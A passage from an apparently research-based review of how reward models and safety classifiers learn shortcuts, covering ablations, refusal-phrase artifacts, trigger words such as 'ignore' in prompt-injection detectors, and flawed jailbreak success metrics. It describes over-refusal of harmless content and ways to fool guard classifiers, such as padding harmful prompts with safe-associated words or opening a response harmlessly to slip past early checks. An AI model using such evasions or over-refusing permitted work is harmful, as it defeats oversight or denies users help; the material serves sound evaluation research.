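| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |

The study concludes that the question matters little and that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent. The Qwen results are weak evidence for this because the reward model added only 2.1 points, which leaves little for any ablation to remove. With Llama, the reward model added 10.4 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, or over a quarter, though most of the gain remained.

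Replacing the question with a wrong one also changed the reward models' scores substantially. With questions from other problems, the Llama solutions they picked were no better than a single unselected one. Putting random numbers into the question changed the scores even more, especially on grade-school problems. A model that ignored the question would have given the same scores whichever question was used. A good reward model's scores should also change when the numbers do, since the old solution is usually wrong for the new question.

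A simpler explanation for the small effect of removing the question is that solutions tend to repeat its important parts. A solution that begins "She sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May" gives a reader most of what they need to check it. But if a solution copies a number wrongly and then reasons without error, neither a person nor a reward model could reliably catch the mistake without the question, so an auditor should score such cases separately.

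Random questions ruined the rankings here, but random prompts barely changed Mao and colleagues' reward gaps. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Nearly all maths solutions are incorrect when paired with the wrong question, so a model that scores correctness has no basis for ranking them, but two chat responses still differ in clarity and tone when paired with the wrong prompt. Mao and colleagues' model had also been trained on the pairs they tested, so it may have memorised some of them.

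### Cutting the response short

Truncation keeps the prompt and removes the end of each response. *Shallow Preference Signals* trained reward models on four preference datasets, keeping either the full responses or only the first part of each. It used the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma as the base and tested every reward model on RewardBench. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Training data | Full response (%) | First 50% (%) | First 40% (%) | First 33% (%) | First 25% (%) |
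|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Training on the first 40% of each response beat training on full responses for Skywork and RLHFlow, but did slightly worse for UltraFeedback and SHP. The half-point gain on Skywork could easily be noise, since the study gives one result per condition. Skywork's results changed much more within individual categories. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%.

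These models were trained on truncated responses but tested on the standard RewardBench, so they aren't strict partial-input baselines, which use the same part of the input in training and testing. In a second experiment that comes closer to this design, the experimenters trained a separate reward model for each of four UltraFeedback criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and measured accuracy on truncated versions of the same dataset. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40% of each response and 70.5% with the first 10%.

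Early text clearly predicts these labels. But the experimenters cut each response to a percentage of its own length, so a response twice as long as the other stayed twice as long, and the truncated data still contained the length signal. To test only the opening, an auditor should take the same number of tokens from both responses and leave out pairs where either response ends before the cut.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a trained reward model, ArmoRM, on responses cut at a fixed length, which makes the test an ablation. Llama-3-8B wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM scored the first 100 tokens of each response and the full response. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81. Some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical.

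Differences between prompts could inflate the correlation much more. If ArmoRM scores every response to some prompts high and every response to others low, partial and full scores will correlate even if the first 100 tokens don't help to rank responses to the same prompt. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 81% of the variance in ArmoRM's combined score lay between prompts. If the partial and full scores shared only this variation between prompts, their correlation would be 0.81. The share was 65% on the original HelpSteer and may differ on UltraFeedback. An auditor should therefore compute the correlation separately for the responses to each prompt.

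### Does quality show early?

The benign explanation for these results is that good responses often start well. *Shallow Preference Signals* gives the example of a user who asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One response opens with the right answer and the other with the wrong one, so a reader can choose after the first sentence. Openings also affect what follows, because a language model generates each token based on the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that starting a response with fewer than ten tokens from a stronger model raised the reward of the finished response. The truncation results on SHP, where people wrote the responses, suggest that the pattern isn't limited to text from language models.

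The other explanation is that openings carry an artifact. For example, the first few words may reveal the source model, and a reward model can learn which source's responses are usually preferred. The gain in reward that Wang and colleagues measured doesn't rule this out, since ArmoRM may just score the stronger model's openings higher. Annotators who skim could also base their labels on the opening, even when the response goes wrong later.

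The RLHFlow results are hard to explain by early quality alone. Halving the training responses raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 59.8% to 83.7%. The full responses contain the same openings, so the model trained on them could learn from the same early signs of quality. Unless the difference is noise, that model must have learned something from the later text that lowered its accuracy on this test, possibly a preference for some feature of length or format.

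To separate the two explanations, an auditor could rewrite the openings so that the style no longer varies but the content does:

1. Cut both responses in every pair to the same number of tokens, and train and test a baseline on the results.
2. Have a language model rewrite all the openings in one plain style, keeping every claim and every error.
3. Ask people to compare a sample of the original and rewritten openings, to check that the rewriting has not changed which response is better.
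4. Train and test a new baseline on the rewritten openings, with the same split.

If the start of a response already reflects its quality, the second baseline should score about as well as the first. If the early signal came from stock phrases or a source model's style, the second baseline's accuracy should fall towards 50%. An accuracy in between would give a rough estimate of how much of the early signal comes from style.

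The rewriting can't detect labels from annotators who stopped reading early. To find those, the auditor needs pairs in which the response with the better opening contains a serious mistake near the end. People who read both responses in full should usually prefer the other one. If the dataset's labels still favour the better opening, the annotators probably missed the mistake, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn not to penalise such mistakes.

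## Testing whether harm labels can be predicted from the prompt

Prompt labels and response labels often differ because language models refuse most harmful requests. But most harmful responses follow harmful requests, so a classifier can predict some response labels from the prompt alone.

### Two labels on the same pairs

Mishra and colleagues kept separate labels for the prompt and the response in each of their 41,944 pairs. The prompt labels came from the four public datasets that supplied the prompts. A language model assigned the response labels by judging whether each response complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, the model agreed with one human annotator 95% of the time and with a second 93% of the time, and the two humans agreed with each other 93% of the time.

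The prompt and response labels matched on only 50.46% of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06:

κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.505 − 0.472)/(1 − 0.472) = 0.06

Chance agreement is 0.472 because 53% of the prompts were malicious and 3.66% of the responses were harmful.

The totals suggest that the prompt label is a useful predictor of the response label despite the low kappa, though a poor substitute for it. Because so few responses were harmful, agreement could not have exceeded about 51% even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt. The observed agreement is close to that maximum, which implies that about 1,500 of the 1,535 harmful responses did follow a malicious prompt. About 7% of malicious prompts drew a harmful response, compared with about 0.2% of benign ones.

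Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts are plainly harmful instructions. The rest are prompt injections, and an injection can be an attack on the system without containing a dangerous request.

Whether a response is harmful also depends on which model answers. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. A classifier that reads only the prompt can't be right about all seven responses when some are harmful and others aren't.

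Even so, a prompt-only classifier could in principle do well. If it correctly identified the 509 dangerous prompts and flagged every response to them, it would catch all the harmful responses with a precision of 43%, for an F1 of 0.60. Not flagging responses to the 159 prompts on which only one model failed would raise its F1 to 0.69.

### Withholding the response

The table shows how Mishra and colleagues' five fine-tuned classifiers performed with and without the response. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.036.

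| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | F1, prompt only | F1, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.528 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.543 | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.132 | 0.807 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.536 | 0.655 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.538 | 0.654 |

Every classifier clearly does better when it is given the response. Even then, four of the five have an F1 of 0.65 to 0.70, about what the hypothetical prompt-only classifier would get. That comparison is rough, because the hypothetical classifier has access to the correct labels and its score covers the whole dataset rather than the test set. Still, an F1 of 0.69 on this kind of data is not enough to show that a classifier uses the response.

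The prompt-only columns come from an input ablation, which can understate how well the labels can be predicted from the prompt. Llama Guard scored 0.052, barely above chance, but LAYA scored 0.510 on the same prompts. The prompts therefore contain a good deal of information that Llama Guard did not use once the response was missing. LAYA's score is the best available estimate of how predictable the labels are from the prompt, but it is probably too low because LAYA also learned from full responses.

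Some of the signal may come from recognising a prompt's source. In Fomin's combined datasets, for example, all the prompts from AdvBench are malicious and all those from Chatbot Arena are benign.

Mishra and colleagues also gave the classifiers the prompt with only the beginning of the response. With the first 30% of the response tokens, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full AUPRC, but four of them had already reached 55 to 72% with the prompt alone. The added tokens made a clearer difference for Llama Guard, whose AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 with 30% of it. Much of this signal probably comes from early refusals, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) treats refusal phrases as a possible shortcut.

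A system for stopping harmful answers midway could use this result, but it would have to set its checkpoints in tokens rather than at a percentage such as 30%, because a response's total length is unknown until it ends. An attacker could also try to evade an early check by asking the model to open with something harmless.

### Training on prompts alone

In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) trained prompt-only models on two datasets of human-labeled responses. In *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. The other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has two responses to each prompt.

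An encoder model turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The auditor averages these lists separately for training prompts whose responses were safe and for those whose responses were unsafe. A new prompt's score is its similarity to the safe average minus its similarity to the unsafe average. Kadadekar kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split and repeated the test with four encoders.

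The prompt-only models did well on the full datasets. Kadadekar then kept only matched data, namely BeaverTails prompts with both safe and unsafe responses and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one of each. The table shows the range of AUROC across the encoders.

| Input | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, full dataset | 0.679–0.731 | 0.741–0.831 |
| Prompt only, matched data | 0.522–0.548 | 0.500 |
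| Response only, matched data | 0.591–0.622 | 0.670–0.738 |
| Prompt and response, matched data | 0.558–0.610 | 0.615–0.705 |

A prompt-only baseline is guaranteed to score 0.500 on PKU-SafeRLHF because the two responses in each pair share a prompt. On BeaverTails, the prompt can still weakly predict the harm label, since a prompt may have, for example, three unsafe responses and one safe one.

Adding the prompt to the response lowered the best score on both matched datasets. The prompt can't help much when every prompt has both harmful and harmless responses, and the encoder has to fit the prompt and response into the same vector. A stronger model might ignore the unhelpful part of the input or use the prompt to interpret the response.

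Part of the prompt's signal in the full datasets is legitimate, but an AUROC of 0.8 on all of PKU-SafeRLHF is weak evidence that a classifier can judge a response. Kadadekar's models are also very simple, so a fine-tuned language model would probably extract more signal from the prompts.

Kadadekar recommends reporting a prompt-only score with any claim about response safety and, where possible, comparing responses to the same prompt. Mishra and colleagues' dataset would allow this comparison, since 491 of its prompts have both harmful and harmless responses. If those prompts are spread evenly, the test set contains about 80 of them, enough for a rough estimate.

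### Harmless answers to harmful prompts

A classifier that relies on the prompt can be expected to mistakenly flag harmless answers to harmful requests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested for this error using a benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard 3 judged each prompt, then judged the response with and without the prompt visible.

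| True labels | Mistake | Prompt visible (%) | Prompt hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, harmless response | Labels both harmful | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt, harmful response | Labels only the prompt harmful | 16 | 26 |

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts push the classifier towards flagging the response, whatever it contains. The direction of both changes fits this, but the effect on harmless answers is only 3 points. Hiding the prompt also made the classifier miss another 10% of the harmful answers, so on these figures the prompt helped the classifier more than it hurt.

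A classifier that had become more reluctant to flag anything would also flag fewer harmless answers and miss more harmful ones. To rule this out, an auditor could set a separate threshold for each version so that both flag the same share of harmless answers, then compare how many harmful ones they miss. This test is also an ablation, so Llama Guard may do worse without a prompt simply because it was trained with one.

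Llama Guard did much worse on harmless prompts with harmful responses, getting over 99% of these cases wrong, often by labelling both parts safe. Hiding the prompt made little difference, so the prompt does not seem to explain these errors. Annotators could mark a text as "sensitive", and the evaluation counted sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive responses as harmful. A borderline prompt with an equally borderline response was therefore counted as a harmless prompt with a harmful response. Some of the errors may reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful.

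Easier cases, where the correct label is harder to dispute, can test the same weakness. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) pairs harmful prompts with responses that only repeat the prompt. Such a response contains all the alarming words but gives no help, so a classifier that flags it has probably based its label on the request.

### When a judge needs the prompt

Researchers disagree about how much the prompt should count in judging whether a response is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues argue that in single-turn requests the harm is usually evident in the response itself, as with explicit instructions or abuse. That is plausible for long answers, but whether a short answer is harmful can depend on the question. For example, "Yes, you can take them together" is good advice about some pairs of medicines and could be fatal advice about others. Mishra and colleagues' labels depend on the prompt by definition,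 because a judge can't decide whether a response complies with a malicious intent without knowing the intent.

Whether an AI agent's action is harmful depends even more on context. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examined a dataset of steps in which an agent calls a tool, for example to send an email. It found 16 groups of calls with the same tool and the same arguments where some calls were labelled safe and others unsafe. A safety classifier, TS-Guard, gave the unsafe calls higher average risk scores in 11 groups and equal scores in the other five. No classifier could have made this distinction from the call alone. However, the dataset labels every step in a harmful task unsafe and every step in a benign task safe. The result shows that the labels depend on context, but whether an innocuous step in a harmful task should count as unsafe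 is a question of policy.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, take a middle position: the verdict should rest on the response, with the prompt as context for reading it. Bayes' rule makes the distinction precise. For a prompt x and a response y,

log [P(unsafe | x, y) / P(safe | x, y)] = log [P(y | x, unsafe) / P(y | x, safe)] + log [P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] + log [P(unsafe) / P(safe)]

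The first term on the right measures how much more likely the response is under the unsafe label than under the safe label, given the prompt. The second depends only on the prompt and measures how much more common such prompts are among unsafe examples than among safe ones. The third is the overall balance of labels.

An ordinary classifier learns the whole sum. Lek and colleagues' classifier, LLaDA-Guard, scores a response by the first term alone, and they report that the prompt leaks into its verdicts less than with other classifiers. Leaving out the second term doesn't guarantee less leakage, because they train the score to match the labels and the model always has access to the prompt. It could still learn to favour "unsafe" after certain prompts.

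Whether the second term is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. In Mishra and colleagues' data, a malicious prompt multiplies the odds of a harmful response by roughly 30. A filter meant to minimize mistakes on similar traffic should use that information, especially when a response is ambiguous. But in a benchmark that compares how safely models respond to harmful requests, using it would count against a model that responds well, so the labels should depend on what the model wrote.

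An auditor can estimate how often context is needed by having people label a sample of responses twice, first without the prompt and then with it. If a label changes, the prompt was needed to judge that response. If adding the prompt changes people's labels for 5% of responses but changes a classifier's output for 20%, the classifier is probably using the prompt for more than interpreting the response.

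### Alarming words in prompts

For prompt labels, an auditor needs a slice narrower than the whole prompt, and the narrowest is a single word. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in the training data of the classifier WildGuard by local mutual information:

LMI(w, label) = P(w, label) × log [P(label | w) / P(label)]

The first factor is large when the word and label often occur together, and the second is large when the word strongly predicts the label. If the labels are balanced, a word that appears in 10% of prompts, 80% of which are labeled harmful, scores about 0.038. A word that appears in only 0.1% of prompts, all of them labeled harmful, scores 0.0007. The measure therefore favors cues that could affect many predictions over rare words like "bomb".

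The words that best predicted the label were ordinary ones. The five strongest cues for "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while words such as "Write", "Generate" and "Create" pointed to "harmful". Many of the prompts were synthetic, and the harmless ones tended to be questions and the harmful ones commands.

To test trained classifiers, the experimenters made prompts by randomly combining words from the 100 most associated with harm. The classifiers WildGuard and NemoGuard flagged more of these meaningless prompts as the number of words grew, and they flagged fewer prompts made from random vocabulary. The experimenters also added up to 100 words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard then accepted as many as 135, compared with about 40 without the extra words, while WildGuard accepted only 20.

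Even these classifiers use more than individual words. The harmful prompts in XSTest, a test set from 2023, contain far more safe-associated words than harm-associated ones, yet WildGuard flagged 91.5% of these prompts. Some of the reliance on words is also useful. When the experimenters subtracted an estimate of the harm-associated words' effect from WildGuard's output, average precision over six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

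XSTest tests for the reverse error, in which a classifier flags a harmless prompt because it contains an alarming word. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" in a question about ending a computer process, and its classifier wrongly flags only 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. OR-Bench, a later test of the same kind, is harder. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest but 39.9% on OR-Bench, where it caught nearly all 683 harmful prompts but wrongly flagged about 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless prompts in OR-Bench contain about twice as many harm-associated words as safe-associated ones, while in XSTest the proportions are reversed.

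False alarms are also common in classifiers that detect prompt injections. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) measures them with a test set called NotInject. Li and Liu compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words such as "ignore". A language model wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of these words, and Li and Liu checked them by hand. The four open classifiers they tested were right on less than 60% of the sentences. Li and Liu compare this with the 50% expected from guessing. However, a classifier that never flags anything would score 100% because every sentence is harmless, so the result means little without the classifier's detection rate on real attacks.

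Harmful-looking sentences could also score high for reasons other than their trigger words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* by removing the trigger words from the 113 sentences that contained three. The table shows how often five classifiers flagged harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts (%) | Prompts with trigger words (%) | Same prompts, trigger words removed (%) |
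|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison, since the ordinary prompts differ in many other ways. Trigger words account for over half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms and nearly all of PromptGuard2's, though PromptGuard2 flagged only 13 sentences with the words and 2 without them. LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half the sentences after the words were removed, so something else in them must trigger it. Deepset flags most harmless prompts of any kind.

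Language models trained to resist injections can have the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that such models wrongly rejected 25 to 71% of harmless content and missed 73 to 86% of attacks that avoided the usual cues. It attributes both failures to reliance on shortcuts such as trigger words and the position of the text.

Li and Liu also describe a quick check that needs no test set. They gave a trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the classifier flags is a candidate shortcut. The check can't find shortcuts that depend on a combination of tokens, and a classifier may treat a token differently on its own than in a sentence.

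*The Illusion of Intent* removed predictive words from the inputs of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal states. The probes' AUROC for detecting malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the words mattered a great deal. A probe with no information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones almost every time, so the edited prompts must still have contained a strong but misleading signal.

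The same paper proposes testing with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary and differ only in intent. If both prompts in every pair contain exactly the same words, a bag-of-words baseline must score 50%, just as a prompt-only baseline does when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Most real pairs won't match exactly, so the auditor should train the bag-of-words baseline on them to see how well words alone still predict the label.

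## Testing safety data for refusal phrases

When a dataset labels responses as harmful or harmless, refusal wording is one of the first cues to check. Most refusals are harmless, so some correlation between refusal wording and the harmless label is legitimate. But common ways of building these datasets strengthen that correlation, and a classifier can then learn to detect refusal wording instead of harmful content.

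### How refusals come to separate the labels

To train a classifier on responses, developers need both harmless and harmful answers to harmful prompts. A language model with safety training refuses most of these prompts, so it is an easy source of harmless answers. The harmful answers usually come from a model without that training. As a result, most of the harmless answers are refusals and almost none of the harmful ones are.

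In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the dataset WildGuardMix by sending each prompt to a group of eight language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply, then keeping one answer of each kind. The training set has these matched answers for 10,551 harmful prompts and 7,270 benign ones. Matching makes the prompt a poor guide to which answer is harmful, but it leaves refusal as the most obvious difference between the two answers.

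The labelling may have strengthened the link between refusals and harmless labels. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and under the classification prompt that Rao and colleagues give, it checks a response for harm only if the response doesn't refuse. If they used that prompt on the training data, no refusal could get a harmful label, whatever else it contained.

A second dataset, GR-Train, has the same pattern, but it is not independent evidence because 68% of its 127,544 examples come from WildGuardMix. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, made GR-Train by adding written reasoning to four existing datasets.

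### From label counts to a baseline

*When Refusal Looks Safe* counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in both datasets.

| Labels | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Not a refusal, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Not a refusal, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

The simplest baseline predicts "harmless" for every refusal and "harmful" for everything else. Suppose an auditor knows only that WildGuardMix has 10,651 refusals among 21,286 responses, all of them harmless. The baseline is right about those, and its accuracy is

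(10,651 + H)/21,286

where H is the number of harmful responses among the 10,635 that aren't refusals. Without H, the accuracy could be anything from 50 to 100%. The table gives H as 8,341, so the accuracy is 89.2%, compared with 60.8% for always answering "harmless". On GR-Train the same rule scores 93.2%, compared with 52.2%.

On WildGuardMix, the rule flags every harmful response and wrongly flags 17.7% of the harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. Knowing whether a response is a refusal provides 0.59 bits of usable information about the label, out of the 0.97 bits needed to determine it.

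These figures are for a baseline that sees the refusal label, not refusal phrases. Rao and colleagues told the annotators of their test set to count a response that first refuses and then complies as compliance. If the training labels follow the same definition, a harmful response with refusal wording belongs in the table's fourth row, and the zero in the second row doesn't rule out such responses. A response can also count as a refusal without containing a stock phrase, if it steers the user to a safer topic.

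For a phrase-only baseline, the accuracy on WildGuardMix is

(10,651r + 2,294g + 8,341(1 − f))/21,286

Here r is the share of refusals that contain a listed phrase, g is the share of harmless non-refusals that do, and f is the share of harmful non-refusals that do. If r were 80% and g and f were both 10%, the accuracy would be 76.4%. The auditor has to search the responses to find the real values.

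The counts also exclude benign prompts. Compliant answers to those are mostly harmless, so across the whole dataset a baseline would need information on both the type of prompt and whether the response refuses.

GR-Train's refusal labels need a separate check. Most of its examples from outside WildGuardMix come from BeaverTails, which labels responses for harm but not for refusal, so someone must have added the refusal labels later. Subtracting the WildGuardMix counts leaves about 9,500 harmless responses, of which 94% are labeled as refusals, compared with 82% in WildGuardMix. These figures are approximate because *When Refusal Looks Safe* dropped GR-Train examples whose reasoning contradicted their label. But if whoever added the labels treated safe answers to harmful prompts as refusals by default, part of the 93.2% is circular.

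### Adding more varied safe answers

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) started with too few refusals because Mistral-7B, the language model that wrote its responses, complied with many harmful requests. The researchers therefore used another model, Gemma-2-27B, to write 5,200 safe responses, which make up 30% of the dataset's 17,368 prompt-response pairs. Some of these responses refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences, give educational information or turn the conversation to a safer topic.

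Refusals probably still predict the harmless label, since Ghosh and colleagues also treat a refusal as safe by rule. But when many safe answers contain no stock refusal, the absence of one is weaker evidence of harm.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* found that classifiers trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train relied on refusal wording more than classifiers trained on Aegis2 data. The classifiers also differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the training data caused the difference.

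Ordinary benchmark scores would not have revealed this benefit. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier without the 5,200 responses, its F1 for response harm fell from 0.883 to 0.847 on one benchmark, but rose from 0.757 to 0.771 on WildGuardMix's test set and from 0.866 to 0.876 on their own. If refusal wording predicts the label in a test set, relying on that wording doesn't lower a classifier's score.

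The added responses may also have introduced a new artifact. All 5,200 come from Gemma and are meant to be safe, while the rest come from Mistral and include the harmful ones. A classifier could learn to label responses harmless because they are written in Gemma's style. An auditor can check for this with a source-model baseline. Having several models write both safe and unsafe responses would reduce the problem.

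### Counting refusals with a phrase list

Researchers have also used refusal phrases to measure safety. In 2023, studies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) often checked each response against a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". They counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of these phrases. The attack success rate is the share of attacks counted as successful.

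This method makes two kinds of error. It can count a polite non-answer (such as a suggestion to talk to a counsellor), an irrelevant reply, or an empty "Sure, here is a guide" as a success because none of them contains a listed phrase. It can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer comes with a disclaimer that contains a listed phrase. The first error raises the measured success rate and the second lowers it, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

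*HarmMetric Eval* compared phrase lists with other methods. It has four harmful and eight harmless responses to each harmful prompt. Three of the harmless responses are safe replies (a refusal, a warning and a redirection), three are irrelevant, one repeats the prompt and one is an empty promise to help. A method gets credit for a prompt only if it rates all four harmful responses above all three safe replies. It gets more credit if it also rates them above the other five harmless responses.

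| Method | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Phrase lists, three versions | 0.000–0.005 |
| Trained classifiers, six models | 0.112–0.613 |
| GPT-4o as judge, four prompts | 0.507–0.750 |
| Word overlap with a known harmful answer, best version | 0.823 |

The near-zero scores partly reflect strict scoring. A method that independently classified each response with 90% accuracy would get all seven required responses right for only 48% of prompts. But the phrase lists also do badly on the task they were made for. The list from GCG, a well-known 2023 attack, separated all four harmful responses from the plain refusal for only 30% of prompts, and from the redirection for 3%. GPT-4o did so for at least 93% of prompts with every version of its instructions.

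False matches explain part of this. One of the listed strings is "illegal", which appears in 15% of the benchmark's harmful prompts, so a harmful answer that repeats the request can count as a refusal. The scores for harmful versus irrelevant responses show how common such matches are. Neither kind of response should contain a refusal phrase, and the benchmark gives half credit for a tie, so a prompt gets at least half credit if none of its four harmful responses contains a listed phrase. The GCG list scored only 0.221 on this comparison, which means that at least one harmful response contained a listed phrase for at least 56% of prompts.

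The judges also made errors. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o was supposed to treat an empty promise to help as harmless, but it gave these promises an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

The best method in the table, ROUGE-1 recall, measures how many of the words in a known harmful answer appear in the response. Longer responses tend to contain more of them, and the benchmark's refusals and empty promises are only a sentence long, so a baseline that used only length might do well on those two categories. Length couldn't explain all of ROUGE-1 recall's performance, since the method also scored 0.750 on irrelevant responses, which are full-length answers to other harmful prompts.

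Phrase lists look more useful when the task is only to detect refusals. On WildGuardMix's test set, Rao and colleagues' list reached an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4 and 88.6% for WildGuard. But about a third of those responses are refusals, so calling every response a refusal would give an F1 of 50%.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that false positives directly inflate the attack success rate. If t is the true rate, the measured rate is

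recall × t + false positive rate × (1 − t)

When few attacks succeed, the second term dominates. Suppose 10% succeed, and a phrase list recognises all of those but also counts 30% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then 37%. Real discrepancies can be much larger. For one family of attacks, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a language model as judge. If the judge was right, phrase matching counted about 96% of the failures as successes.

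Researchers still use phrase lists because they are free, instant and reproducible. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases as its main measure on about 215,000 responses, and also reported results from a language-model judge. Adding a judge is a reasonable safeguard if someone also checks a sample by hand. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that phrase matching correlated poorly with human judgements, and that most of the other methods it tested tended to overestimate jailbreak success.

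### Judges that favour apologies

Refusal wording still influences safety judgments when a language model replaces a phrase list. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges, using responses to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that was identical except for an added apology, and said which was safer or whether they tied. The correct answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the percentage it lost.

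In the second test, which was closer to normal use, the judges compared responses from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added an apology to all its responses. They repeated both tests with wordier versions of the responses. The table shows results for seven of the 11 judges.

| Judge | Apology, near-identical pairs | Apology, change in win rate | Wordiness, near-identical pairs | Wordiness, change in win rate |
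|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 |

The first test exaggerates the practical effect, because even a slight preference can decide a comparison when nothing else differs. The changes in win rate are smaller but still large enough to reverse the ranking of two similarly safe models. Wordiness hardly mattered in the second test, although general-purpose judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study tended to prefer wordier answers. The judges here were rating safety instead of overall quality, which may explain the difference. All of these judges are models from 2024 or earlier, so an auditor should repeat the test on the judge in use.

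Agreement with human annotators is a poor check for this bias. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, and 80% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones contain an apology. A judge that only looked for apologies would be right 85% of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that larger judges agreed with human annotators more often than smaller ones from the same family, but weren't consistently less sensitive to apologies.

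They also tried a jury of three models chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. A majority vote was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies still affected it. Another suggestion, which they didn't test, is to ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation.

A biased judge can also create an artifact when developers use it to label data. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge with the strongest preference for apologies, and Rao and colleagues used a slightly later version of it to label WildGuardMix. They asked it about single responses, so the bias may have been weaker. In a check of 500 examples, its labels matched those of human annotators 95% of the time for refusal but only 82% of the time for response harm. An auditor could check whether the mismatches are more common among responses with refusal phrases.

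### When a refusal is good evidence

*When Refusal Looks Safe* calls the link between refusal wording and harmlessness spurious, because a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content. That is a good argument against relying on phrases, but it doesn't apply to a response that only declines the request, which gives no harmful help. A classifier should use that fact, just as a reward model may have good reason to favour the apologies in RewardBench 2.

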